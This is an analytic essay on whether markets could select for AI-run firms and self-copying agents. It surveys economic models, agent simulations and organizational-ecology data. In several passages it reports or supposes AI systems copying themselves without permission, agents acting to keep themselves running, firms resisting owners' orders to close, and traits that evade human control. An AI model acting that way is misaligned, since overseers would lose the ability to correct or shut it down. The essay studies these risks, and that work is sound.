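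The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels addressed this question in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. They argued that selfish replication in ecosystems reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems, and that several current techniques push AI toward open-ended evolution.

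They also doubted that breeding AI would stay safe. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers selected animals for traits that didn't weaken human control, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken it. The summary adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help evade that control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

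Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July 2026 that AI remains domesticated and that the danger is further off than the original paper suggested. He had made the case at greater length in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which discussed the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite themselves. The original *PNAS* paper had used the system as an example of movement toward an ecosystem, but Boudry classed it as breeding because humans chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents reproduce. He also noted that decades of selection for stronger chess programs haven't made them harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI-run firms, though, because a chess program can't sign contracts or buy computing power.

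Müller, Steels and Szathmáry objected that when anyone can copy and modify a model, many users and competitors shape which versions succeed, so the process looks more like ecology than selective breeding. Boudry answered that crops and dog breeds also came from thousands of uncoordinated breeders, and that varied preferences should make AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type. His argument is persuasive when those selecting the models want different things, but much less so when they all reward the same trait.

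In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) pointed out that breeders of complex AI can judge only its outward behavior, which limits their ability to detect rare catastrophic failures. They also cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without permission. They agree that evolution didn't produce this behavior, but it shows that uncontrolled copying is possible. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepted that breeders would see only behavior but replied that this was true of nearly all animal breeding. He also argued that a language model has no interests of its own, because its future copies don't depend on whether it deceives anyone.

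Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed checking whether a deployment can become an evolving lineage by looking for five things: the ability to create new instances, changes that persist in the copies, ways of producing variation, selection pressures such as market performance, and access to outside resources. An AI-run firm that could open copies of itself, edit its instructions and pay for its own servers would have all five. Rana and Singh also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and configurations. For firms, such records would provide evidence of descent, which a register of opening dates does not.

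### Who breeds firms

Boudry and Friederich describe consumers as the main source of market selection. They concede that competition can produce results nobody intended, but they don't equate it with blind natural selection. Several groups may select among firms, as breeders select among animals, and each group sees different traits.

An owner is the closest equivalent to an ordinary breeder, because she can close a firm, copy it or rewrite its instructions if she understands what it does. If she owns 200 AI-run firms and copies the ten most profitable every quarter, she is selecting for profitability. A clause that makes a firm hard to close could be copied along with whatever makes the firm profitable, even if she has never read the clause.

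Lenders may select for persistence on purpose. A bank wants its borrowers to last at least until they repay, so it prefers firms with steady income and large reserves. It may also forbid the owner to withdraw those reserves or replace the controlling software without the bank's consent. Even with humans controlling which firms expand, the result could be a population of durable firms that their owners find hard to correct. Boudry's point about diverse breeders barely applies here, because almost every lender wants to be repaid.

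Customers mostly select firms without meaning to. Darwin distinguished methodical breeding from unconscious selection, in which people favor certain animals without planning to change the breed. Someone who buys the cheapest bread helps decide which bakeries survive, but she probably knows nothing about their dividend rules. The same market can therefore breed firms for low prices while something closer to ecosystem selection shapes their internal rules. The economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes have modeled whether profit-seeking buyers would weed out machines that favor producing more machines.

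A firm has no breeder in the ordinary sense if it holds its own money, pays for its own computing and has no owner able to shut it down. Small software agents that fund themselves already exist, but funding themselves is not the same as reproducing. Customers would still affect how much money such a firm had, and a court or hosting company might still close it. If regulators closed most of these firms but missed those that moved abroad in time, fast-moving firms would be disproportionately common among the survivors. Later firms would become better at escaping only if they were copies of those survivors.

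## Mathematical models of which firms markets keep

Economists have usually expected owners, lenders and customers to favor firms that maximize profit. According to this market selection hypothesis, competition removes firms that don't, so the survivors behave as if they maximized profit, whatever their managers intend. If it holds, an AI-run firm that piled up cash for its own sake would eventually lose to one that served its owners. In several mathematical models, whether this conclusion follows depends on who can claim a firm's cash and who can copy the firm.

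### The case for profit maximizers

Economists associate the hypothesis mainly with Milton Friedman. In a 1953 essay, he argued that a business gains resources to expand if its behavior is, for whatever reason, consistent with maximizing returns, and loses them otherwise.

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, had argued more modestly that a firm survives by making some profit, not the most possible, and by being better than its actual competitors. When outcomes are uncertain, every choice leads to a range of possible profits, so a manager who has to choose between a higher average and a narrower range has no single maximum to aim for. Selection can still change a population in a predictable direction. If wages rise and no employer adjusts its workforce, firms that already use little labor will have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm will use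 less labor.

Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. In an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. If many AI-run firms were started, a few could likewise last a long time by luck.

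Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked when selection would favor firms that maximize profit. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, observed that this critique is less well known than Friedman's essay. One condition is that firms' behavior persists, which the selection argument about AI-run firms also assumes. Winter and Richard Nelson later argued that the ranking of decision rules by profitability may also change with market conditions. For example, a delivery firm with spare vans may earn less than its lean rivals when demand is steady, but more once lean firms dominate the market and none of them can handle a busy week.

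Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied a model in which firms cannot borrow and each owner divides her revenue between her own consumption and her firm's next purchases. If two owners are equally patient, the firm that consistently earns a higher return drives out the other. This supports Friedman, but patience matters as much as profitability. Suppose one owner takes in $1.10 for every dollar she invests and reinvests 90% of her revenue. Her capital shrinks by 1% a year, since 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. Another owner takes in only $1.08 but reinvests 95%, so her capital grows by 2.6% a year and her less profitable firm eventually displaces the first. An AI-run firm that never pays a dividend reinvests everything, so it could displace more profitable firms whose owners spend part of the revenue on themselves.

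Blume and Easley then added a capital market. If all investors correctly predict which firms will be profitable, they never fund the others, so there are no unprofitable firms for selection to remove. If investors disagree, those with mistaken beliefs can grow richer and keep unprofitable firms in business indefinitely.

Firms large enough to influence prices can also survive by harming their rivals. Schaffer's *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* showed that a firm may gain from such spite even though it gives up profit. Suppose a firm floods the market with cheap goods, costing itself $2 million and each competitor $5 million. The firm no longer maximizes its profit, but it gains $3 million relative to each competitor.

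### Payouts and bankruptcy

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Friedman's. They defined profit as the expected value of all future payments to owners, with later payments discounted. In their model, a firm starts with some reserves, its earnings fluctuate randomly, and it fails when the reserves reach zero. The person running the firm decides how much to pay the owners.

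Suppose a firm has reserves x = 10, gains an average of m = 1 a year, and has a yearly variance of s = 10. It loses money in more than a third of years. If it pays out nothing, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp(−2mx / s) = 1 − exp(−2) ≈ 86%.

The chance of failure falls exponentially with reserves because a firm has to lose its reserves in stages. A firm with reserves of 20 has to fall to 10 before it can fall to zero. Each fall has a probability of exp(−2), or 13.5%, so the chance of both is about 1.8%. Doubling the reserves therefore squares the chance of failure. Most failures happen early because reserves grow on average. Of the hoarding firms that fail, nearly nine in ten do so within 20 years.

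A firm can pay its owners something and still have a chance of lasting forever. If it pays a steady amount w each year, m − w replaces m in the formula. With payments of 0.5 a year, the chance falls to 63%. The chance reaches zero if the firm pays out its whole average gain.

Dutta and Radner proved that a profit-maximizing firm follows a different policy. It pays out nothing while its reserves are below a certain cap, and everything above the cap. An additional dollar in reserve makes failure less likely, but the benefit shrinks as reserves grow, and at some point the owner would rather have the dollar. Since reserves never exceed the cap, a long enough run of losses can always exhaust them, and over unlimited time such a run is certain to come. The firm therefore fails with probability one, and its average life is finite. With a cap of b, that average is

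(s / 2m²) · exp(2mb / s) · (1 − exp(−2mx / s)) − x / m.

In the example, a cap of 10 gives an average life of about 22 years, and a cap of 20 gives about 226. The best cap depends on how heavily owners discount the future. Dutta and Radner's formulas give these values for a firm that starts with reserves of 10:

| Yearly discount rate | Best cap on reserves | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21 | 275 years |
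| 5% | 12.5 | 42 years |
| 10% | 7.6 | 10 years |

Dutta and Radner concluded that if some founders in every period choose policies that allow their firms to last forever, practically all surviving firms will eventually be ones that don't maximize profit. This can take a very long time. Suppose investors fund 99 profit-maximizing firms and one hoarding firm every year, and owners discount at 5%. The number of profit maximizers levels off at about 99 × 42, or 4,200. Hoarding firms that never fail accumulate at 0.86 a year, so they need about 4,800 years to catch up. If ten of every hundred new firms hoard, they need about 440 years.

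### Who would fund a hoarding firm

Dutta and Radner showed that some of these firms would still attract investment, as long as firms differ in how productive they are. Suppose the best firm can generate payouts worth $1.50 for every dollar invested, while investors accept $1.20 because that is what they get elsewhere. The founder can promise investors 80% of what a profit-maximizing firm would pay out and keep the other 20%. If she leaves her share in the firm, it holds more cash than a profit maximizer would, and it may still be solvent when the profit maximizer would have failed. From then on, it can pay out less than it earns on average and may last forever.

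A human founder has to give up her own income to keep the surplus in the firm, but an AI-run firm with no founder to pay could keep it by default.

The result fails if anyone can copy the most productive firm at once and without limit, because no surplus is then left for a founder to hoard and investors fund only profit maximizers. An AI-run firm is closer to this case than any human-run firm, since its files can be copied in seconds. But its customers, licenses and reputation take longer to reproduce, and in the model any delay leaves some room for hoarding firms. Dutta and Radner also found that the result holds even without a limit on copying if starting a firm involves no unrecoverable costs, which might be nearly true of a firm made of software.

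### What owners can do about it

Hoarding cash usually makes a firm worth less to its owner. At a discount rate of 5%, the profit-maximizing firm in the example is worth about 17.5 to her. A firm that pays her a steady 0.5 a year is worth about 8, which is less than the 10 it holds in cash, and a firm that never pays is worth nothing. An owner who could demand payouts would therefore do so. When the profit-maximizing firm fails, she can put 10 into a replacement that is again worth 17.5, and she gains if the start-up costs are below 7.5. She could keep replacing failed firms this way for centuries, although a register would record each one as a failure.

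The hoarding firm's advantage therefore matters most where nobody can claim the cash, because the owner has signed away that right, the shareholders are too scattered to act, or the firm has no owner. Even then, an outsider might buy the firm for its reserves. Dutta and Radner left takeovers out of their model but expected them to limit hoarding unless they were very expensive. Takeovers are expensive partly because the buyer loses the old management's knowledge. A buyer of an AI-run firm could keep the software and change only the dividend rule, so takeovers might discipline AI-run firms more effectively than human-run ones.

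Dutta and Radner cite an earlier model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive eventually outnumber profit maximizers, but the few remaining profit maximizers hold most of the wealth.

### Machines that make machines

Dutta and Radner's firms can last, but they do not reproduce. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modeled an economy in which machines use electricity to make consumption goods and new machines. Each machine's software specifies how many units of output, h, go first to making new machines with the same software. The rest becomes consumption goods. Managers decide only how much electricity a machine receives, so they can unplug it but cannot edit its software.

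Suppose H machines share one unit of electricity and produce 4H / (1 + H) units of output. One machine produces 2 units, one to replace itself and one for people to consume, which is the most they can get. Three machines produce 3 units but need all of them to replace themselves, leaving nothing for people. The efficient software has h = 1. The danger is that a copying error gives some machines a higher h.

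If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop such machines from spreading. In the example, the efficient machine's electricity costs 1. A machine with h = 1.5 that receives the same electricity makes 1.5 machines and 0.5 units of consumption goods. If buyers pay nothing for its copies, it earns 0.5 and costs 1 to run, so its manager unplugs it. But Ely and Szentes also describe an equilibrium in which all machines sell at the same price. In that equilibrium, the manager has no reason to unplug the machine, and its descendants spread even though everyone can read their software.

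If buyers know nothing about the software, all machines must sell at the same price and receive the same amount of electricity. Any machine that makes slightly more than one copy of itself then spreads. In the only stable equilibrium, machines make only machines and humans consume nothing. No mutant can spread in this equilibrium because no machine receives enough electricity to make more than one copy of itself.

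Ely and Szentes's main result concerns the cases in between. Buyers see a reading of how many machines the seller's machine produced, with an error of at most a in either direction. An efficient machine's reading therefore never exceeds 1 + a. Even if buyers destroy every copy that comes with a higher reading, a machine with software h leaves on average

h × G(1 + a − h)

copies, where G gives the probability that the error is small enough for the reading to look normal. Suppose readings are accurate to within 10% and large errors are rarer than small ones, with a probability that falls in a straight line to zero at the limit. A machine that makes 10% too many copies gives itself away half the time and leaves 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.55 copies, so its line dies out. A machine that makes 1% too many gives itself away only 0.5% of the time. It leaves 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005 copies, and its line grows.

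More accurate readings don't remove the problem, because there is always a smaller excess that they miss. The gain from making additional copies is proportional to the excess, while in this example the risk of detection is proportional to its square. Ely and Szentes proved that any opacity therefore makes the efficient equilibrium unstable and leaves zero consumption as the only stable outcome.

### How much depends on the assumptions

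The proof assumes that the probability of an error falls smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size. If all errors within 10% were equally likely, a machine that made 1% too many copies would be detected 5% of the time, so it would leave 0.96 copies on average and die out. The assumption is reasonable because most measuring errors probably become rarer as they get larger, but it means that "any opacity" covers less than it seems to.

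Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading, and they don't suspect a machine if an efficient one could have given the same reading. Buyers who knew that faulty software existed could pool their readings. In the example, averaging about 70 readings from machines with the same software would be enough to distinguish a 1% excess from noise. Buyers would need records of which machines shared an ancestor, and some researchers want AI developers to keep records of this kind.

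Small mutations must also be possible, since buyers would catch a jump from h = 1 to h = 1.5. Small drifts seem more plausible in a numerical setting, such as the share of revenue that a firm spends on opening branches, than in program code. Apart from mutations, machines in the model copy themselves exactly, so the selection term of the Price equation accounts for nearly all of the change in the average trait.

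Ely and Szentes's most consequential assumption is probably that only machines can copy software. In the zero-consumption equilibrium, machines and electricity are both free. Without this assumption, anyone who had kept the original software could load it onto a free machine, make consumption goods at no cost, and sell them to people who had none. A founder with a backup copy would be a breeder in Boudry and Friederich's sense, who chooses which software reproduces. The model also omits courts that could order a recall and governments that could ration electricity to machines that make only machines.

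Finally, the machines' software multiplies in this model, rather than the firms. Each firm is one machine with a manager who decides how much electricity to buy. An AI-run firm might behave similarly if it spent slightly too much of its revenue on founding copies of itself and its accounts were too noisy for investors to notice the overspending. But investors can replace a firm's software or refuse to fund the copies, and the proof doesn't cover markets where they can do so.

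Neither proof shows how quickly selection would work. Ely and Szentes determine whether a rare variant would grow, but don't trace the path from the efficient economy to the one without consumption. Blume and Easley found examples in which prices cycle or move chaotically, so an economy may never settle at an equilibrium. If buyers destroyed every suspicious copy and readings were accurate to within 10%, the fastest-growing variant in the example would need about 2,800 generations to rise from one machine in a million to half of all machines. With readings accurate to within 1%, it would need about 276,000. If a generation lasted a week, the first would take about 54 years and the second about 5,300.

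The proofs show that competition can fill a market with hoarding firms or self-copying machines under stated assumptions, but they don't show how likely this is. The likelihood depends on quantities that the models take as given, such as the share of founders who hoard, the rate at which software drifts, and how strongly performance affects growth. Economists have measured the last of these in human-run firms.

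## Simulated populations of self-funding software agents

An experimenter can record every founding, failure and copying error in a simulation, and so can measure some of the quantities that the proofs assume. The results hold only under the rules the experimenter wrote.

A well-known precedent is Tierra, a simulated world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. It began with a self-copying program of 80 instructions (Ray 1995). Copies of this program competed for memory and processor time, and copying errors introduced variation. According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, a routine called the reaper removed the oldest programs or those that made the most errors. Ray gave the programs no goal, but parasites soon appeared that reproduced by running their neighbors' copying code. Unplanned strategies can therefore spread among programs that have no intentions, although Tierra's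 programs, unlike self-funding agents, had no customers or bills.

### Servers that pay their own rent

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) describes EternalSeedBox, a fleet of self-copying rented servers that share freely licensed videos and pay their own rent. Each server, or node, holds a Bitcoin wallet and checks its finances every twelve hours. If it has less than 30 days of rent prepaid, it buys more. If it has enough to spare, it rents a server for a child node, installs its own software there and gives the child 40% of its remaining Bitcoin. A node within two days of losing its lease sends its money to the richest node it can identify and lets the lease run out. The nodes follow fixed rules and contain no language model, so they are closer to Ely and Szentes's machines than to AI-run firms.

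Only one trait varies between nodes. Dogariu and Pouwelse call it caution, c, and keep it between 0.35 and 0.9. A node may have a child only if it could still pay 60 × (1 + c) days of rent afterwards, which is 81 days at the lowest caution and 114 at the highest. The child's caution is

c′ = c + 0.2 × (0.5 − c) + e,

where e is a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The middle term pulls each child a fifth of the way back to 0.5, so a parent with a caution of 0.40 has children that average 0.42. Variation and heredity are therefore built in, and of Lewontin's conditions only differential reproduction remains to be observed.

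Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the real node software on one workstation, with a private copy of the Bitcoin network and a mock server market. In the first run, the founding node received €10,000 and the fleet earned nothing. The fleet founded 33 nodes, all within 25 days. The first expired on day 49 and the last on day 153. If the founder had never reproduced, the same money could have covered its server's rent for 3,061 days, or more than eight years.

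In the second run, the nodes received simulated income. Dogariu and Pouwelse counted 268 births and 190 deaths over 510 days, and after the initial growth, usually 40 to 80 nodes were alive. The median node lasted 60 days, while a few lasted for most of the run. Nodes that earned a lot early could pay for several children and still keep a surplus, so the children of a rich minority kept replacing the poorer nodes that expired, which were the majority. As with California's private schools, the population persisted although most of its members failed quickly.

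### Whether selection favored low caution

Dogariu and Pouwelse concluded that selection favored low caution. They compared the less cautious half of the nodes with the more cautious half, leaving out the first 200 days because levels of caution did not yet vary enough. In periods with income, the less cautious nodes had 0.0294 children a day and the more cautious ones 0.0198. The less cautious nodes also had a lower death rate in periods without income, at 0.0066 a day compared with 0.0088, although Dogariu and Pouwelse had expected caution to help in those periods.

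The difference in deaths could easily be luck. If each half had a total of 4,000 node-days without income, the two rates would correspond to about 26 and 35 deaths, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

The difference in births is larger, but the caution rule accounts for only part of it. By Dogariu and Pouwelse's formula, a node with a caution of 0.35 must gain 64 days of rent between children. At 0.677, the highest value in their counts of living nodes, it must gain 77. If all nodes gained money at the same steady pace, the least cautious would have children about 20% more often than the most cautious. The actual gap between the two halves was about 50%. Short periods of income could widen the gap, since a node that is a few days late may miss its chance. Inherited wealth could also widen it, because a rich node's children receive both its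 money and roughly its caution, so one lucky family with low caution would make low caution look advantageous.

Average caution by generation is ambiguous. It fell to about 0.46 or 0.47 in the first five generations, then rose to 0.50 in the sixth and about 0.56 by the eighth. If low caution speeds up reproduction, the families that reached an eighth generation within 510 days should have been among the least cautious. But few nodes got that far, so the 0.56 average comes from a small group of related nodes.

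The population at day 450 also seems to count against the claim, because the low and high thirds of the caution range held similar shares. But the boundaries between the thirds are not symmetrical around 0.5. In a large population without selection, the inheritance rule alone would eventually produce the shares in the third column:

| Third | Caution | Expected without selection | Living nodes at day 450 |
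|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.350–0.432 | 21% | 40% |
| Middle | 0.432–0.504 | 31% | 16% |
| High | 0.504–0.677 | 48% | 43% |

Low-caution nodes were about twice as common as the rule predicts and high-caution ones slightly less common, which mildly supports Dogariu and Pouwelse's conclusion. The middle third had held 43% of nodes at day 90, and they took its later decline as a sign of selection toward both extremes. Part of that decline would have happened without selection, because accumulating copying errors shrink the middle third from about 44% of the first generation to 31%. One or two successful families could explain the rest.

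Only one run had income, so luck and selection are hard to separate. The inheritance rule also hides selection by pulling average caution back toward 0.5. If selection lowered average caution by 0.01 in every generation, the average would settle at 0.46 instead of continuing to fall.

The simulated economy also favored nodes that reproduced early. Dogariu and Pouwelse set income at about ten times rent because their test network dropped about half of the payments, so nodes may have received up to five times their rent. Total payouts rose with the number of nodes, so a new node took no income from the others. The workstation could not run many more than 60 nodes, so payments stopped when the fleet reached that size and resumed when it fell to 40. These pauses were too short to ruin nodes with small reserves. If low caution did win, the prolific type beat the durable one in conditions that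 suited the prolific type, and the run doesn't show what would happen in a long slump.

A live fleet would face harder conditions. Dogariu and Pouwelse estimate its storage cost at €241 per terabyte a month, about ten times the commercial rate, and do not specify how users would pay. Each node would also check a public code repository every minute and install any update, so whoever controlled the repository could change the software on every node.

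### Markets for language-model agents

Unlike EternalSeedBox, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included repeated runs and a control without selection. In each run, 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. Every agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with one whose prompt was a reworded version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

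One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94% on average over ten runs. Another market had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token, or fragment of text, they wrote. Average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37% to 10%. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less. By the end, prompts in this market contained instructions such as "Silence is mandatory." The agents did not know the payment rule or their results, so they could not have planned these changes.

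In the control, the experimenters removed two agents at random each round and copied random survivors. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, though the change was not statistically significant. The process that reworded prompts may therefore favor careful work even without selection, and may account for part of the rise in the first market. The collapse in the second market went in the opposite direction, so selection is the likely explanation. In eight of that market's ten runs, but in none of the control runs, every agent alive at the end descended from a single founder.

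These results are the most direct evidence so far that bankruptcy and copying can spread an unrewarded trait among language-model agents. They are weaker evidence on whether a market would do so unaided. Pilgrim and colleagues chose the parents by profit, and the simulated customers kept paying for wrong answers. In the last round of the second market, the average agent was still losing money, earning 100 units and spending 160, so the population would have been shrinking if the experimenters had not added replacements.

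Markets of this kind can also produce useful agents. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for the right to take the next step in solving a problem. Each winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, and rewards for correct solutions entered the economy at the end. Agents also paid rent. Bankrupt agents were removed, and wealthy ones served as models for new prompts. On a set of mathematics problems, the best run raised accuracy from 15.9% to 57.0%, compared with 51.9% for a single agent without the others' restrictions. The average run reached only 43.9%. Because the money in this economy came from correct answers, selection for wealth largely favored accuracy.

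### Agents that act to keep operating

None of these experiments tested whether agents try to stay in operation. Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, came closer with 24 simulated worlds, each with six agents and lasting 25 days, using models from the GPT and DeepSeek families. Every agent began with 38 units of energy, used 3 a day plus 0.08 for each call to its model, and stopped permanently at zero. Each day, agents could compete for three cybersecurity tasks worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also talk, vote and give each other energy.

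In twelve of these worlds, half with an elected leader who assigned the tasks and half with a powerless one, agents transferred energy 86 times. Of these transfers, 34 went to agents that had too little energy for the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients were still running after that charge. In a separate world without tasks, agents sent 83 messages and made no transfers. Zhang and Shang also removed the instruction to survive from four worlds, and agents rescued each other about as often as before. When energy was only a displayed number that could not stop an agent, transfers fell from 41 in comparable worlds to 1, and rescues fell from 12 to none. The agents still competed for tasks, however, with 89 contested elections across four worlds. The rescues therefore seem to have depended more on whether running out of energy could stop an agent than on the instruction to survive.

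The agents tried to keep going but did not last long. The 72 agents in the twelve worlds lived an average of 11 days, or 791 days in total. An agent that never called its model or earned anything would have lasted 12 to 13 days on its initial energy. Together, the agents earned 944 units of energy, about a quarter of what they used, and they used much of their energy on calls to their own models.

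In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) found harsher behavior in older models. When two starving agents met, GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3%. Calling the situation a game reduced GPT-4o's attack rate to 16.7%. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per figure, so only large differences between models are meaningful.

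Both studies test whether agents act to keep operating, not whether selection favors agents that do. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, agents that lasted made no copies of themselves, and nothing replaced those that stopped. Masumori and Ikegami let agents reproduce in some trials, but all the agents in a trial shared the same model and instructions, so they had no inherited differences for selection to act on. *OpenLife*, a project in which six live agents have to earn their running budget, does not test selection either.

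### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to combine competing AI-run firms, heritable policies, scarce customers and repeated runs. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026) describes market dominance and competitive entry as "largely unexplored" for marketplaces of AI agents.

In such an experiment, each firm would consist of several agents that follow a written policy on prices, reserves, payouts, new branches and what to do when an owner orders the firm to close. A new firm would inherit its parent's policy with small changes. Customers would have a fixed budget. If 200 customers each spent €10 a week and a firm cost €40 a week to run, the market could support at most 50 firms, and another firm would have to take sales from the others.

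Some parts of such a simulation already exist. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), language models run firms that compete in the same market. When two of them faced each other, prices settled above the level that standard theory predicts for competing firms. Such prices could affect selection by keeping badly run firms in business.

The experimenters would also need to vary how new firms arise. In some runs, founders could start the same mix of firms every month, regardless of how earlier firms fared. In others, founders could imitate successful firms, much as 512 simulated users imitate their more successful peers in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026). In a third set, firms could pay for their own offspring, as EternalSeedBox nodes do. Prolific firms should have their best chance of outcompeting durable ones in this third set.

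Each version would need a control in which firms close and reproduce at random, because traits also change without selection. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, the selected part of a model's inherited code adapted while the rest drifted. The experimenters would also have to treat each run as one observation, because the firms within it are related. Through drift alone, a policy of delaying closure would become more common in about half of all runs, so a single run would prove little. Drift would make the policy more common in all ten of ten runs only about one time in a thousand.

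Owners in the experiment should order some firms to close on random dates. The experimenters could then see whether policies that delay closure spread even though no customer or investor rewards them, and whether firms with such policies last longer, grow larger or leave more copies. Some runs should include a slump long enough to exhaust small reserves, because EternalSeedBox's pauses were too short to test caution.

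## Historical counts of foundings and failures, and the effect of nearly free entry

Historical records lack a simulation's controls, but they involve real customers and bankruptcies, and some cover more than a century. Ecologists have compiled them for car makers, labor unions, newspapers, banks, breweries and many other populations. Typically the number of organizations grew slowly and unevenly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off or fell. The usual explanation is density dependence, the theory that foundings and failures depend on how many organizations of the same form already exist. The theory separates how easy it is to start a firm from how many firms a market has room for. This distinction is useful for thinking about AI-run firms because AI may change how easy they are to start much more than how many the market can support.

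### Familiarity and crowding

Hannan and Carroll set out the standard version in a 1992 book. *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations* (Carroll, 1996) describes how founders of a new form face wary investors, have to educate suppliers and customers, and struggle to recruit employees. Each additional organization makes the form more familiar, until people take it for granted. Ecologists call this legitimation and treat legal approval as a separate influence. The benefit shrinks as density grows, since the thousandth restaurant adds almost nothing to people's familiarity with restaurants.

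Competition, by contrast, grows faster as firms are added. Ten firms form 45 possible pairs of rivals and a hundred form 4,950, so competition rises roughly with the square of density, the number of firms. A newcomer therefore helps the other firms when there are few of them but hurts them when there are many. As density increases, the founding rate should rise and then fall, while the mortality rate should fall and then rise.

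The usual equations, with N for density, are:

foundings per year = a · N^α · exp(βN²)

yearly mortality per firm = c · exp(θ₁N + θ₂N²)

The theory requires α and θ₂ to be positive and β and θ₁ to be negative. The factors a and c cover everything other than density, such as the cost of starting a firm. Foundings peak at N = √(α / −2β), and mortality is lowest at N = −θ₁ / 2θ₂.

### Unions and car makers

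Hannan and Freeman estimated the founding equation for American national labor unions from 1836 to 1985. They traced 633 unions and counted 479 foundings, leaving out unions that arose from mergers or splits. Over the same period, 203 unions disbanded and 270 disappeared in mergers. The number of unions stayed near zero until the Civil War, grew very rapidly between about 1881 and 1905, and peaked at 211 in 1954. Foundings peaked half a century earlier, at 19 in both 1897 and 1903, when there were far fewer unions.

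Hannan and Freeman's estimates of α = 0.423 and β = −0.000021 imply that the founding rate was highest when there were about 100 unions. At 211 unions, the rate would be about a third lower, other things being equal. They calculated that foundings alone were consistent with a ceiling of about 340 unions, and suggested that the actual number stopped well short of this partly because unions also disbanded more often at high density. Factors other than density also affected foundings. After the two main union federations merged in 1955, the founding rate was only about half of what would be expected from density and recent foundings.

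The growth of industrial unions, which organized everyone at a workplace, also reduced the founding of craft unions, which organized single occupations. Craft unions had no such effect on industrial ones. Competition between AI-run and human-run firms could be similarly one-sided, with a large increase in one kind reducing foundings of the other but not the reverse.

American car-making shows why counts of firms need to be complete. Carroll and Hannan identified 2,149 producers between 1885 and 1981. Almost 350 existed at once at the peak, around 1910, so the older figure of 180 companies for all of 1903 to 1924 must have missed many. More than 3,000 other organized attempts never produced a car. Leaving out firms that made fewer than ten cars a year would have excluded Buick, Olds and Packard in their early days.

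By 1945, fewer than 50 car makers remained. The basic model can't explain such a steep fall, because it predicts that a population rises to a ceiling and stays there. It also has trouble explaining revivals. The number of American brewers rose from 43 in 1983 to more than 400 in 1995, long after breweries had been accepted as a normal kind of business. Carroll argued that microbreweries and brewpubs were new subforms that had to win their own acceptance. This is plausible for beer, but a theory that can add a subform whenever numbers recover is hard to refute. Carroll conceded that ecologists had no good way to predict when a new subform would appear.

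Carroll also noticed that young industries often resemble social movements, with founders devoted to a cause or a way of life. Enthusiasts might similarly keep the first AI-run firms open at a loss. If so, the traits of those firms would be weak evidence of what market competition favors.

### Born in crowded times

To explain the steep declines, Carroll and Hannan proposed in 1989 that crowding at the time of founding permanently raises an organization's mortality. They added a term to the mortality equation for F, the number of organizations at the time of founding. In its simplest form, the term multiplies mortality by exp(δF). Founders in a crowded market may find too little capital or the better niches already occupied. If δ = 0.002, a firm founded among 300 others has a mortality about 50% higher than one founded among 100, and the difference persists for life, even if most of the 300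 soon close.

Many studies have found this effect. Carroll thought it might be the most robust part of the model, although the estimates are usually too small to explain a decline like that of the car makers.

The effect makes it harder to identify the traits that help firms last. If a few AI-run firms start one year and thousands start the next, the early ones may outlive the rest because of when they started. Founders who copy the oldest firms would then spread whatever settings were common in that first year. The effect may also depend on how experienced the existing firms are. *Imprinting and Inertia* (2015) argues that experienced incumbents put more pressure on newcomers than young ones do. If so, a market full of AI-run firms a few months old might have a weaker lasting effect on new entrants than the same number of established companies.

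### Disputes about what density measures

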